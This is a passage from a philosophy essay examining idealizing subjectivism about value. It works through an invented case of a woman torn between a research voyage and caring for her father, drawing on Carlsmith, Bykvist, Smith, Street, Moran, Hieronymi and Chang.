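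The proposal improves on self-ratification because approval comes before each change instead of after it. The wave-counter would approve of the surgeon, but Marta would never let him start. The proposal also improves on fixing the whole procedure now, since each new self can reconsider how to continue. It resembles Yudkowsky's plan for a dynamic that improves itself, but takes smaller steps.

However, a person can approve of each step without approving of where the steps lead. Suppose Marta's concern for her father is 70 out of 100, and each version of her will accept a successor whose concern differs from her own by no more than one point. Forty steps could take her down to 30, with each version approving of the next, although Marta as she is now would refuse to become that person. Thirty steps in the other direction could take her up to 100.

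One could let the original Marta veto the result, but Yudkowsky gives a good reason to hesitate. He points out that many Americans who wanted to abolish slavery in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If they could have inspected the year 2000 and rejected it, they might have prevented changes that most people now regard as moral progress. Either the original person or the idealized one may be wrong about the result, and the idealizer has no independent value by which to decide between them.

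A person can also refuse to take any steps toward an ideal self. A man who endorses only what his teachers told him would not approve of becoming someone who questioned it, so he would stay as he is. If an idealizer forces him to take the first step, he has not approved that step.

The commenter thought idealization was a useful guide to what is good but doubted that it works as a definition. He or she expected the guide to lose its usefulness quickly once the first few small steps had fixed the most obvious problems. People would then face hard questions about which idealizations are best, and eventually about what to value. Marta doesn't need a theory to know that she should sleep, check how long the ship stays away, and talk to her father before she decides. After that, she may still have to choose whether to spend her next month of reflection at sea with the crew or at home with him,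 and she may reasonably suspect that this choice will affect what she ends up wanting.

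## When equally good idealizations disagree

Even if Marta settles how she ought to reflect, her reflection may be path-dependent, meaning that its result varies with the order in which she encounters the same information or experiences. Carlsmith thinks ordinary life is often like this. Someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency in Delaware, so he moves there with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. If he had met someone else first, he might now care about very different things. An advisor who lived many lives one after another would face the same problem.

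A path-dependent account can still give a single answer about what is valuable for Marta. An idealizer could stipulate that she reads everything in alphabetical order, though there would be no reason to prefer that result to the one she would reach by reading in reverse order. If several orders are equally good and lead to different results, the account is indeterminate, meaning that it gives no single answer.

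Indeterminacy is different from ignorance. If Marta doesn't know how long the ship stays away, there is an answer, and she can ring the shipping office to get it. Suppose she had a complete record of what she would want after every possible course of reflection. If her only problem were ignorance, she could look up what is valuable for her. But if the account is indeterminate, the record would show that she chooses the ship after some courses of reflection and her father after others, and she still couldn't use it to determine what is valuable for her.

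### Two books in two orders

An invented example shows how this can happen. Marta gives weight w to achievement and 1 − w to looking after her father, where w is between 0 and 1. She will go to sea if w is above 0.5 and stay at home if it is below, and she starts at 0.5. Reading Book A, the biography of a great explorer, moves w halfway to 1, so that it becomes (w + 1)/2. Book B is a memoir by a man who nursed his dying mother, and reading it moves w halfway to 0, so that it becomes w/2. Both books are accurate, and she has no reason to read either first.

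If she reads A and then B, her weight goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.375, so she stays at home. If she reads B and then A, it goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625, so she goes to sea. The order matters for any starting weight w, because A then B gives (w + 1)/4, while B then A gives (w + 2)/4, which is 0.25 higher.

Reading more won't settle the matter if she alternates between the books. Her weight goes 0.75, 0.375, 0.688, 0.344, 0.672, 0.336 and so on, approaching a cycle of two thirds after A and one third after B. Book A raises one third to two thirds, and book B lowers it back to one third, so her weight never converges to a limit she could approximate. She could predict her weight after a thousand readings to many decimal places, but only if she knew which book she would read last.

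Marta's starting values, meanwhile, have almost no effect on where she ends up. Each pair of books divides their influence by four, so after ten pairs, a person who began by caring only about achievement and a person who began by caring only about her father would differ by less than a millionth. The result depends instead on which book she happened to read last. This ought to worry an idealizing subjectivist, who wanted the ideal self's values to develop out of the person's own.

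An idealizer could average the two weights to get 0.5, but the average depends on Marta's reading list. If she read A twice for every reading of B, her weight would cycle through 5/7, 6/7 and 3/7, and the average would be two thirds.

Real readers are less easily swayed than this, and a book usually affects people less the tenth time they read it. If each rereading moved Marta less than the one before, her weighting might well stabilize, but the result could still depend on which book she read first. Although the example does not show that people actually behave this way, it shows that an idealizer cannot assume that longer reflection brings anyone closer to a fixed point.

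### Preferences that change with the life chosen

Idealized selves can also disagree because living a certain life changes what a person wants. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) imagines a philosopher who can either teach in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever he chooses, he will come to prefer it. Bykvist also imagines an unmarried person who knows that marriage would give him perfectionist ideas about marriage and make him prefer to be single. If he stays single, he will keep his lower standards and prefer to be married.

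Full information would sometimes lead such selves to agree. A bachelor may want to be married only on condition that he would still want it afterwards, and he will lose interest when he learns that he wouldn't. But somebody who thinks marriage is sacred wants to be married whether or not he would still want it later. Bykvist thinks this is characteristic of ideals. For example, he now wants to be honest in the future even if he has become dishonest by then. So two selves with different ideals can each know exactly how the other feels without changing their minds.

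One could try consulting just the selves who would live the two lives in question, and call one life better if both of them prefer it. Bykvist shows that this can rank lives in a circle. To adapt his example, suppose Marta could also teach at a local school:

- At sea, she would rank teaching first, the ship second and staying at home last.
- At home, she would rank the ship first, staying at home second and teaching last.
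- As a teacher, she would rank staying at home first, teaching second and the ship last.

Of the three idealized selves, those at sea and at home prefer the ship to home, those at home and at school prefer home to teaching, and those at school and at sea prefer teaching to the ship. Ranking the options by majority therefore puts the ship above home, home above teaching, and teaching above the ship, even though each self's preferences are consistent.

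Bykvist's own solution is to have each possible self judge only the life she would be leading, instead of judging every life from a single vantage point. The better life is the one that the person living it would favour more. Suppose that if Marta stayed at home, she would score her life there at 0, which is neutral, and life on the ship at −2. If she went to sea, she would score life on the ship at 6 and life at home at 8. She would prefer home in either case, but Bykvist counts the ship as better for her, because she would score her life at 6 if she were living on the ship and at 0 if she were living at home.

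Bykvist's method gives definite answers without putting one self in charge of the others. It requires comparing how strongly different possible selves favour their lives, which he defends by saying that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. A more serious worry is that the method rewards lives that make people easy to please. The surgeon's wave-counter, for example, might favour her life very strongly. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes have already passed the right tests of rationality and authenticity, so he still needs an account of those tests. His theory also covers only well-being, and Marta's concern for her father is not about how much she would like her life with him. If Bykvist is right, she has no single ideal self to approximate even where her own well-being is at stake. She would have to forecast how each life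 would seem to her while she was living it, and compare the forecasts.

### Whether ideal selves would agree

A defender of a single target can hope that the disagreements would disappear with enough information and thought. Michael Smith gave a well-known argument for this in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He claimed that people have reasons for action only if all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. Otherwise, he thought, a person's reasons would depend arbitrarily on the desires she happened to start with. He was optimistic about convergence because moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped end disputes that once looked as hopeless as today's.

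Smith did not expect everyone to like the same drinks. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to a bar that serves good wine. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, thinks this handles tastes well but not ideals, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach, but he is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. So rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes and also share their ideals, including personal ideals that nobody thinks are morally required, such as always dressing fashionably. Marta may have two such ideals, if she wants to look after her father even if she stops caring about him and wants to do good science even if she loses interest in it.

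Sobel also doubts the historical evidence. Many of the arguments that produced moral agreement in the past contained mistakes, relied on religious authority, or addressed people who already shared a moral vocabulary or were in a poor position to object. Such agreement is weak evidence of what all possible rational agents would want, however different they were at the start. He also finds it hard to take seriously the idea that he would have no reason to avoid pain if rational agents failed to converge.

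Hallvard Lillehammer observes that Smith puts every agent through the same rational process and makes them all aware of the relevant facts, which suggests that any disagreement must come from the desires they bring to it. But Marta starts with the same desires whichever order she reads the books in, and she still ends up with different views, so an argument for convergence must also rule out effects of order. Agreement between people is not enough either, because two people who read the books in step would come to agree almost perfectly and then keep changing their minds together forever.

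In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls his earlier attempt to show that some things are desirable "a failure". To explain why, he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers the other's premises, finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them and reaches reflective equilibrium, Shinger as a utilitarian and Shcanlon as a contractualist. To show that one of them is not an ideal reasoner, Smith would have to show that that philosopher started from bad premises. But he cannot say which premises are bad without assuming what is desirable.

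Smith's replacement argument, in *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), starts from the idea that an agent is a being that can learn about the world and act to satisfy its desires. An ideal agent has these abilities to the highest degree and uses them robustly, so that she would not easily have failed. But what a woman can do at fifty depends on whether she ruined her health or deceived herself at thirty, and on whether other people help her or get in her way. If she succeeds only because her earlier self and her neighbours happened to wish her well, her success is partly luck. Smith concludes that ideal agents must all want everyone to have these abilities, and must want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. A person has reason to do what her ideal counterpart would want her to do, so everyone has reason to help and not to interfere, whatever they now want. Beyond that, they have reason to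 do as they like.

The step from one agent's security to her desires about everyone else is hard to accept. Marta's abilities are safer if her neighbours want to leave her alone, so she has reason to hope that they do. It is less clear why she would be a worse agent if she were willing to interfere with her neighbours' abilities. Smith answers by counting the company of other ideal agents as part of what makes an agent ideal, but anyone who doubted the step will probably doubt this too.

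In *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, Sharon Street (2012) defends the view that almost nothing about what to value follows from being an agent. She calls this view Humean constructivism, after Hume's claim that reason alone does not tell us which ends to pursue. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula could have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. Human beings do have many reasons in common, but she thinks this is because they happen to share a nature and start from similar values.

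This kind of similarity might be enough for practical purposes, since Marta does not need to agree with Caligula. But human nature seems to include both ambition and love of one's parents, so it might lead every idealized person into the same conflict as Marta. Smith's argument does not settle her choice either. The reason to help concerns everyone's abilities, not specifically her father's, and Smith admits that the weights of the reasons are vague. He hopes further reflection on freedom, equality and similar values will make them more precise. If it doesn't, he suggests people may have to settle the weights by personal commitment, or by social rules when many strangers are involved. If he is right, Marta can learn some things that any ideal self would want, but she can't expect to learn everything she needs to know.

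### What all the acceptable selves endorse

An idealizer who gives up on complete agreement can still use the points on which idealized selves agree. She can say that something is valuable for Marta if all of Marta's acceptable idealized selves endorse it, not valuable if none do, and unsettled otherwise. Carlsmith is sympathetic to tolerating a good deal of this indeterminacy. He expects that none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so it would be a mistake for him to do either, even if those selves disagree about much else.

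Suppose the weights Marta's acceptable selves give achievement cover the whole range from one third to two thirds. The scores below are invented, and each total is the weighted average of the two scores.

| Option | Achievement | Care for her father | Total when w = 1/3 | Total when w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years on the ship | 10 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Staying at home | 1 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Resigning after a month at sea | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
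| A post with short voyages | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

All the selves agree that resigning after a month is the worst option and that the post with short voyages is the best. Marta therefore has a good reason to look for such a post, even though nobody has settled how much achievement matters. But if no such post exists, the selves with weights above a half choose the ship and those with weights below a half choose home.

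When equally good idealizations disagree, it doesn't follow that neither option is worth choosing. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises a similar problem for Street, arguing that when a person's judgments conflict, a constructivist has to say she has no reason for any of her options, which is implausible. An idealizer can avoid this by testing each claim separately. Every acceptable self thinks that the research matters and that Marta's father matters, so both claims pass, and the only unsettled question is which option is better.

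How much the selves agree depends on which ones count as acceptable. If the wave-counter is included, she can veto almost everything. If only selves with weights above 0.55 are included, they all choose the ship, but only because someone set the cutoff there. Going by the majority would stop one eccentric self from overruling the rest, but an idealizer would then need a way of counting selves, since she could produce as many nearly identical ones as she liked by varying what Marta had for breakfast before reflecting.

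The method is therefore most useful for conclusions that hold under any reasonable way of deciding which idealized selves are acceptable. Marta can still improve her decision by dropping options that all the acceptable selves reject. But once only the ship and home are left, neither choice brings her closer to her ideal self, because some of her ideal selves would choose the ship and others would choose home.

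### Betting on agreement

A person who doesn't know whether idealizations agree might bet that they do. If they agree, she will miss something important by keeping her present convictions. If they don't, all the outcomes are equally good, so she loses nothing by following one of them. On this reasoning, everyone should be willing to defer to idealized reflection, however unlikely agreement is.

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of posts on moral anti-realism, objected to this wager in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He thinks it makes sense for people whose values are still unformed, but that someone with firm convictions who accepts it may give up something she thinks is worth fighting for in order to follow a procedure's fairly arbitrary outcome.

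Suppose, with invented numbers, that idealizations have a 30 per cent chance of agreeing. If they agree, she gains 10 by deferring. If they don't, she loses 5, measured by what she now cares about. The expected gain is 3 and the expected loss is 3.5, so she should not take the bet. Someone who argues for the wager assumes that she would lose nothing, but with these odds and this gain, she should refuse if she would lose more than about 4.3.

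A defender of the wager can reply that, if idealizations disagree, nothing gives a person's present convictions special authority. That may be so, but the procedure's result has no special authority either, and she is not indifferent between the two. Gloor adds that people find convergence attractive because they hope to feel drawn to certain goals after reflecting as well as they can. Someone with firm convictions may already be in that position, if she has not made any easily identified mistakes.

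A coherent fanatic may also have firm convictions and make no such mistakes, so Gloor's objection applies to him too. It shows that not everyone has to accept the wager, but not that everyone's convictions deserve to survive. As a compromise, Gloor suggests using conservative procedures that a person is fairly confident won't change her thinking drastically. For example, someone who is sure she wants to be altruistic but unsure about population ethics could reflect on population ethics while keeping her altruism fixed. Carlsmith replied that greater confidence seems to favour such caution, though he could imagine very uncertain people choosing it too.

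Marta may be certain that she will never abandon her father completely and quite uncertain about leaving him for two years. She can protect the conviction and bet that her idealized selves will agree about the rest, where she risks little because she has no firm view to lose. But the bet helps only if they do agree. If they don't, it gives her no way to choose between them. She could put off the decision and read more, but the last book she read might sway her, and she would have to choose which book that was.

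## Why an ideal self cannot only look to an ideal self

Suppose all of these difficulties disappeared. There is one right way to idealize Marta, the order of the books makes no difference, and she has finished the process. She knows everything about the ship, her father and herself, she is calm, and she has unlimited time. She still has to decide where to spend the next two years, so she asks which life would be better. An idealizing subjectivist would normally advise her to work out what her ideal self would think, but that doesn't help her decide, because she already is her ideal self.

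Carlsmith thinks some idealizers treat the ideal self much as realists treat independent values, as a standard to discover and conform to. Following Ruth Chang, he calls this attitude passive. An actual person can be passive because she has an ideal self to look to, but her ideal self can look only to herself. Carlsmith's main argument starts from the ideal self's situation.

### A question that comes back unanswered

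On one view, something is good for a person if and only if, and because, she would judge it good with full information. When the ideal Marta wonders whether life on the ship is good, then on this view she is wondering whether she would judge it good with full information. She already has full information, so she is wondering whether she judges it good. But she is asking because she hasn't made up her mind.

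On this view, something is good for Marta exactly when the ideal Marta judges that it is. If she judges the ship good, she is right, and if she doesn't, she is also right, because then it isn't good. The same holds for staying at home and for teaching at the local school. With two possible verdicts on each of the three options, there are eight consistent sets of verdicts, including the one on which nothing is good and the one on which everything is. She would be right whichever set she adopted, so the view leaves open which one she should adopt.

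She can't narrow down the eight by thinking harder, just as no mathematician can work out x from the equation x = x, which holds for every number. The equation x = x/2 + 3 is different because it has only one solution, 6, which a better mathematician may find faster.

Requiring her verdicts to fit together doesn't help much either. If she may call only one option good, three sets of verdicts remain, one for each option. More generally, if a formal requirement treats the options alike and allows her to favour only the ship, it must also allow her to favour only home or only the school. A requirement that treats the options alike can leave a single set of verdicts only if that set calls every option good or none of them good, and neither would help her choose.

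None of this makes the view contradictory. There may be a fact about what the ideal Marta would judge, perhaps because of how her parents raised her, and an onlooker could discover it. Carlsmith grants that the ideal Marta has a way out, since anything she can get herself to believe will be true. But she can't reach that belief by trying to match the standard. A lawyer can treat the law as whatever the highest court will decide and try to predict the decision. A judge on that court would find no reason to rule either way if she considered only how she was going to rule, so she has to look at the statute and the facts of the case.

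The ideal Marta can also look at the facts of her case, and she might judge the ship good because the research could save a fishery. But on this view, the fishery makes the ship good only by leading her to judge it good. She knows this because her full information includes the truth about value. If she treats the fishery as settling whether the ship is good, she is no longer using her ideal judgment as the standard. An idealizer could keep the theory from her so that she judged as if values were independent of her, but then what is valuable for Marta would depend on an ideal self who was mistaken about what value is.

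In a later essay, Carlsmith compares ethics to map-making. If the true map is just whichever map we would draw after ages of thinking about what to draw, then there is no territory. He asks why, in that case, we should behave like scientists investigating one. His best guess is that ethical thinking is a very general form of deciding what to do.

One might therefore build the theory from choices instead of beliefs, so that a person should do whatever she would do with full information. The ideal Marta wants to do what she should, so she asks what she would do with full information. She would try to do what she should, but that is what she is trying to find out. Because she can take only one option, there are three consistent answers this time, and each is again correct if she gives it.

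### Desires that arrive unasked

People form beliefs and choices partly by answering questions, but many desires arise without any question. Someone who has drunk nothing all day wants water without first asking whether it is worth wanting. Carlsmith concedes that a version of idealizing subjectivism based on attitudes like this can avoid the circle. This concession is important because Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton all based their theories on desires.

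Suppose something is good for Marta if she would desire it with full information. The ideal Marta finds that she wants to go to sea and to be with her father, and has no wish to teach. She had these desires before she asked, so only one of the eight sets of verdicts is right, the one in which going to sea and being with her father are good and teaching is not. She could even get this wrong, for example by overlooking how much she would miss her father.

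This answers the circularity objection for desires that arise on their own, but such desires may conflict. Both lives count as good, and the ideal Marta can lead only one. If she plainly wants one more, a subjectivist can advise her to follow the stronger desire, but otherwise she has to form a preference.

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, a summary of his book on self-knowledge, Moran (2004) distinguishes two kinds of question people ask about their own minds. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering a state of mind she is already in. She answers a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making up her mind. "What do I want?" can be a question of either kind. When the ideal Marta asks which life she wants more, and her existing desires don't settle it, she has no existing preference to discover.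 If the better life is by definition the one she would want more, she can't use this definition to decide which one to want.

Some invented numbers show when this happens. Suppose the better life is the one the ideal Marta desires more strongly, and judging a life better adds 1 to her desire for it. If her desire starts at 7 for the ship and 5 for home, only one judgment can be correct. Judging the ship better makes it 8 against 5, which confirms the judgment. Judging home better makes it 7 against 6, so she would still want the ship more and her judgment would be false. But if both desires start at 6, whichever life she judges better ends up ahead by 7 to 6, so either judgment would make itself true.

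The circularity returns whenever judging a life better strengthens the desire for it by more than the gap between the two desires. If the judgment added 3 instead of 1, even a person whose desires started at 7 and 5 could make either judgment correct just by making it.

This is awkward for idealizers, because they tend to want the ideal self's desires to respond to her judgments. For Michael Smith, a fully rational person is motivated by what she judges desirable. So the more rational the ideal self is, the more her judgments should affect her desires, and the more often she will face a question that she can answer correctly either way. An ideal self whose desires ignored her judgments would escape the circle completely, but she might want things she had concluded were not worth wanting.

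An idealizer could count only the strengths that desires have before the ideal self judges between them. This would avoid the circle but leave a tie of 6 against 6 unresolved. It would also prevent reflection from doing much of what idealizers wanted it to do. For example, Harriet didn't choose to take pleasure in the thought of her co-worker suffering, but her wish to be rid of that pleasure seems more like something she arrived at by thinking.

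### From the ideal self to the actual one

So far the argument concerns an ideal self, who doesn't exist. Carlsmith concludes that actual people also have to create some of their values by choosing, often here and now, but he needs several more steps to show this.

The essay's argument requires that someone settle what to value without a standard to match. One reader described a strategy of passing the hardest questions to a version of himself with more time to think, who might then pass them on again. This is sensible if some later version answers. But if every version passes the question on, no one answers it, and a version who does answer is in the same position as the ideal Marta, with no standard to match.

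The ideal Marta already has all the information, and she still has to decide. In another comment on the essay, Lukas Gloor warns against expecting the right answers to stand out to people once they are in an ideal state of reflection. They may still have to make one difficult judgment after another, with no guarantee that they are doing it the right way.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues for a more general gap between information and decision. Timothy Williamson thinks that many moral claims are true independently of anyone's mind, and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane replies that even if this is right, knowing as a matter of fact what we ought to do does not settle what to do. If he is right, a realist who knows that the ship is the better life still has to decide what to do, but she has a fact to match her decision to. The ideal Marta's problem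 is worse, since on her theory there is no fact about which life is better until she has responded. Carlsmith's argument depends on the ideal Marta's problem, so it can succeed even if Clarke-Doane is wrong.

Carlsmith also holds that the need to choose arises during idealization, not only at the end. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too has to consider whether his idealization includes reading it. If he read it, he would think that it had opened his eyes, but now he thinks it would be closer to brainwashing. He can forecast the result perfectly, but that doesn't settle which view of the book is right. He has to decide whether to trust the process before it has produced an ideal self who could advise him, and different decisions would produce different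 advisors.

The process is hypothetical, so the choices within it are hypothetical too. This weakens the argument that actual people must face such choices because the choices come up at every stage and actual people are at the first. If one procedure were authoritative, the actual altruist would not have to decide whether to read the novel. The procedure would include it or leave it out, or a hypothetical version of him would decide, and he could rely on the result. He has to decide for himself only if nothing authoritative fixes the procedure. There are good reasons to think that nothing does, but they come from the difficulty of choosing a procedure, and the choices the ideal self faces don't add to them.

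### Predicting the choice and adopting it

An actual person can follow her ideal self's choice, an option the ideal self lacks. Suppose a forecaster who has never been wrong about Marta tells her that, with full information, she would find the two lives evenly balanced and then choose the ship. Marta could just go to sea. This would not be circular, because the choice she follows is her ideal self's. She could remain passive, but her ideal self would have to create a value by choosing it.

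The ideal Marta can't use the same method. If she resolved to do whatever the forecaster predicted, any prediction would come true, and the forecaster would have no basis for choosing one. He can predict her choice only if something other than his prediction influences it.

Moran's distinction suggests an objection to the actual Marta's use of the forecast. He borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to give up gambling. The gambler can judge the strength of his resolution from his past behaviour, as a friend might. But the resolution lasts only as long as he stands by it, so he can't rely on it to stop him as a locked door would. Moran describes bad faith as the tactic of replacing the demands of one point of view with those of the other, or of switching between them to avoid the demands of both. If Marta told her father that she was not really choosing to leave him,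 because her ideal self had already chosen, she would be using the forecast to deny that the decision was hers.

She doesn't have to use it in this way, though. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran considers a question from his commentators Heal and Reginster about whether looking at oneself from a spectator's point of view is in itself a way of evading responsibility. There are good reasons to think it isn't.

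Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, rejects the idea that predicting and deciding belong to separate points of view that people should not combine. She thinks they differ because they answer different questions, each based on different reasons. A tennis player may predict that she will lose a match because her opponent is better, or decide to lose it because she wants to save her strength. She expects to lose in both cases, but evidence about her opponent bears on whether she will lose, while her wish to save her strength bears on whether to lose.

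Hieronymi agrees with Moran that you cannot decide what to do just by predicting what you will do. She imagines that neuroscientists have put a chip in a man's brain and truthfully told him it will make him go for a walk at lunchtime. He is sure he will go. But to walk intentionally, he still has to decide to, and he will decide by thinking about the reasons for taking a walk.

However, she denies that being certain what one will decide interferes with deciding. Suppose a woman's best friend is confident that she will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend and so believes it too, but she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects she will. She can keep thinking about them without suspending her belief. If anything, she will be more impressed by how well her friend knows her as she comes to lean towards adopting.

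According to Hieronymi, people who think that certainty leaves no room for a decision are confusing certain outcomes with outcomes that our decisions can't affect. It usually makes no sense to decide about outcomes we can't affect, even when they are uncertain. For example, someone with an unchangeable 30 per cent risk of a genetic illness should plan around the risk, even though she doesn't know whether she will fall ill. In the adoption case, the woman is certain of the outcome, but it still depends on her decision.

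So Marta can take the forecast seriously without being in bad faith, but it remains unclear how the forecast gives her a reason to go to sea. The woman who adopts a child does so because of the child, and her friend's prediction does not make adoption worthwhile. A predicted decision can be a reason when a plan depends on it. For example, a whistle-blower may go ahead partly because she is confident her resolve will hold, and Marta's confidence that she would not resign after a month is a reason to accept the post. But none of Marta's plans depend on what her ideal self will do, because that self will never exist.

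The forecast could still be useful as evidence. If Marta's ideal self would choose the ship because of something Marta doesn't know, she has good reason to follow that choice, as she would follow the advice of a doctor who had seen her test results. But this forecaster has said that the lives would be evenly balanced once she knew everything, so her ideal self's choice isn't evidence that the ship has any further advantage.

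An idealizer can answer that Marta doesn't need evidence. If her ideal self's choice constitutes what is valuable for her, then the ship is the better life for her, and saying she may ignore that choice begs the question against the theory. This is fair, but it brings back Enoch's demand for a reason to give the ideal choice this authority. The usual reason is that the ideal self is better informed, but here all her information left the matter open. If the ideal self may settle it by choosing, it is hard to see why the actual Marta may not. The forecaster has told the actual Marta that nothing she could learn would decide it, so she is now about as well placed to make this choice as her ideal self.

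Actual people rarely have such a forecaster. They usually don't know whether the facts they are missing would favor one option, so they have a reason to inquire further or defer to someone better informed. The argument therefore shows only that when the ideal self's verdict would be a free choice, predicting it gives the actual person no reason to adopt it unless she already has some reason to let that self decide for her. It doesn't show that people must create their values whenever they are unsure what to value.

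Even someone who adopts her ideal self's choice has to decide to do so. Carlsmith emphasizes this, saying that hypothetical selves cannot settle what a person should value unless she chooses to let them. That is true, but it proves less than he wants. A patient also decides to take her doctor's advice, but her decision doesn't create the standards of medicine.

### An ideal self one would reject

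A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the murderous wizard in the Harry Potter novels. The friend seemed to feel that he would have to accept that self's values as his own. Carlsmith thinks the friend could instead reject that self and the parts of him that produced it, however strong they were, and work towards a different ideal. Carlsmith says this would be true even if every idealization procedure led to the same self, because what the friend would become is just another fact for him to respond to.

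Carlsmith might mean only that the friend is able to refuse. That is surely right, but people can refuse to follow any standard, so it doesn't show that the ideal self lacks authority. If a realist discovered that cruelty was good independently of what anyone thought, he could refuse to be cruel, but his own theory would imply that he was making a mistake. Carlsmith must also mean that the friend would not be making a mistake by refusing, or at least not one that the ideal self's verdict is enough to establish. An idealizing subjectivist who thinks that this self constitutes what is valuable for the friend has to disagree.

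Most people will side with Carlsmith about the friend. But the friend is horrified because he is kind, or at least wants to be, and this was true before anyone mentioned Voldemort. If he rejects his ideal self out of kindness, he is holding on to a value he already has. The case therefore supports a theory on which actual attitudes matter most, such as Hubin's, at least as well as it supports the view that people create their values by choosing. To support Carlsmith in particular, it would have to involve someone whose present values were divided about the ideal self, as Marta's are about going to sea.

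People whom idealization would improve may also reject their ideal selves. A cruel man might learn that full information and long reflection would make him gentle, and find this disgusting. If the friend may reject his Voldemort, this man may reject his gentler self on the same grounds. Carlsmith can still oppose him, and the man may have other desires that count against his cruelty. But Carlsmith can't say that the man's ideal self shows he is wrong.

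The prediction itself does not excuse the friend for becoming worse. Hieronymi discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen White in which Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, has heard a friend's embarrassing secret. He expects to reveal it sooner or later, so he reveals it now to impress people, which is clearly wrong. In another version, he expects to reveal it later, when it would do much more harm, so he reveals it now to limit the damage, which may be acceptable. Hieronymi explains the difference by saying that someone who plans around a bad decision he expects to make should still be guided by the reasons he would want to act on if he could count on himself. In the first version, Pierre acts instead on the same reasons that make the later decision a bad one.

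Carlsmith's friend would be like the first Pierre if he reasoned that reflection would make him a Voldemort anyway, so he might as well enjoy some cruelty now. It would be much more reasonable for him to treat the forecast as a warning and avoid the kind of reflection that would change him. His reason for carefully predicting his ideal self's values would then be to avoid adopting them.

### Which versions survive

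The circle is most damaging to theories that base value on the ideal self's judgments about what is good, or on what she would do if her only aim were to do what she should. Agreement among ideal selves wouldn't solve this problem. Even if a thousand ideal selves adopted the same one of the eight sets of verdicts, none could have reached it by consulting the theory, and they would have been equally right to adopt any of the others.

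A theory based on judgments can avoid circularity if the judgments are about something other than what they are supposed to determine. Dorsey's theory makes what a person values depend on what she would believe under suitable conditions. If the relevant belief were that an option fits her ideals, she could check it by comparing the option with her ideals. But if the belief were that the option is good for her, and being good for her consisted in her having that belief, she would have nothing independent to check it against.

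An idealizer could also keep the simple theory but stop using it as a guide. Utilitarians often say that the best action is the one that produces the most happiness, but that people may produce more happiness if they don't calculate it each time. Similarly, an idealizer could say that a person's ideal judgments determine what is valuable for her, but that she should make those judgments by thinking about research and fathers. This version withstands the objection, because the theory can be true even if nobody uses it to decide. But an idealizer who defends it has to accept Carlsmith's main point, that the ideal self judges without a standard to match and will know this if she knows everything.

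Theories based on unasked desires hold up best. They fit people who plainly want one thing more than another, and an actual person can sensibly try to estimate what she would want in this way. Railton's advisor also avoids the problem if she simply finds herself wanting one thing for the person she advises. But if the advisor is torn between two options, and what is good for the person is by definition whatever the advisor ends up wanting for that person, then the advisor has the same problem as the ideal Marta.

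Street's constructivism also avoids the circle, because it doesn't require anyone to consult a hypothetical self. But where Marta's present judgments leave open whether to go to sea or stay at home, she has no verdict to approximate, and whichever she does, she will have settled the matter herself.

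## Creating reasons by commitment

Carlsmith thinks that if everything Marta's ideal self knows and wants leaves open the choice between the ship and her father, someone has to create a value by choosing. He admits he has no worked-out account of how a person does this. Ruth Chang has the most developed one. In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (2021) and several other papers, she argues that people can create reasons for themselves by an act of will.

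According to the orthodox view, which Chang calls the Passivist View, rational agents recognize the reasons they have and respond to them appropriately. If you will be late unless you hurry, you have a reason to hurry, and you should notice it and act on it. She thinks this view has dominated philosophy for at least twenty-four centuries. According to her alternative, the Activist View, rational agents also create some of their reasons.

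Both realists and subjectivists can be Passivists. Suppose that being good with numbers is a reason for someone to become an accountant. A realist might say this is because an accounting career is valuable for people with that talent, whatever they want. A subjectivist might say it is because this person wants to spend her days working with numbers. They disagree about where the reason comes from, but on both views she cannot decide whether to have it.

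Chang groups reasons based on desires with reasons based on independent values and calls them all given reasons, even though a person's desires are her own. Chang's argument uses an example adapted from Elizabeth Anscombe. If someone offered you a million dollars to want to eat a saucer of mud for its own sake, you could want to eat it for the money, or pay a hypnotist to give you the desire, but you couldn't acquire the desire just by willing to. By this test, idealizing subjectivists are Passivists as well, because Marta can't decide what her ideal self would want.

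A created reason rests on a person's own willing, which she controls directly. Chang favours a mixed theory in which some reasons come from the will and others from independent normative facts.

In *Three Dogmas of Normativity* (2022), Chang says that philosophers mostly assume without argument that all reasons are given rather than created, and she offers what she calls a modest reason to doubt this. Philosophers who base reasons on desires seem to imply that a man who doesn't care about his future agony has no reason to avoid it. Those who base reasons on independent facts have trouble explaining what those facts are and why they bind anyone. The two sides have argued for centuries without much progress, which Chang takes as a hint that they share a false assumption. The hint is weak because her own theory includes given reasons as well as created ones, so it still faces the dispute about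 where the given ones come from.

### Parity

Commitment has a role only where given reasons don't settle a choice. Chang thinks this happens often, because two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this relation parity.

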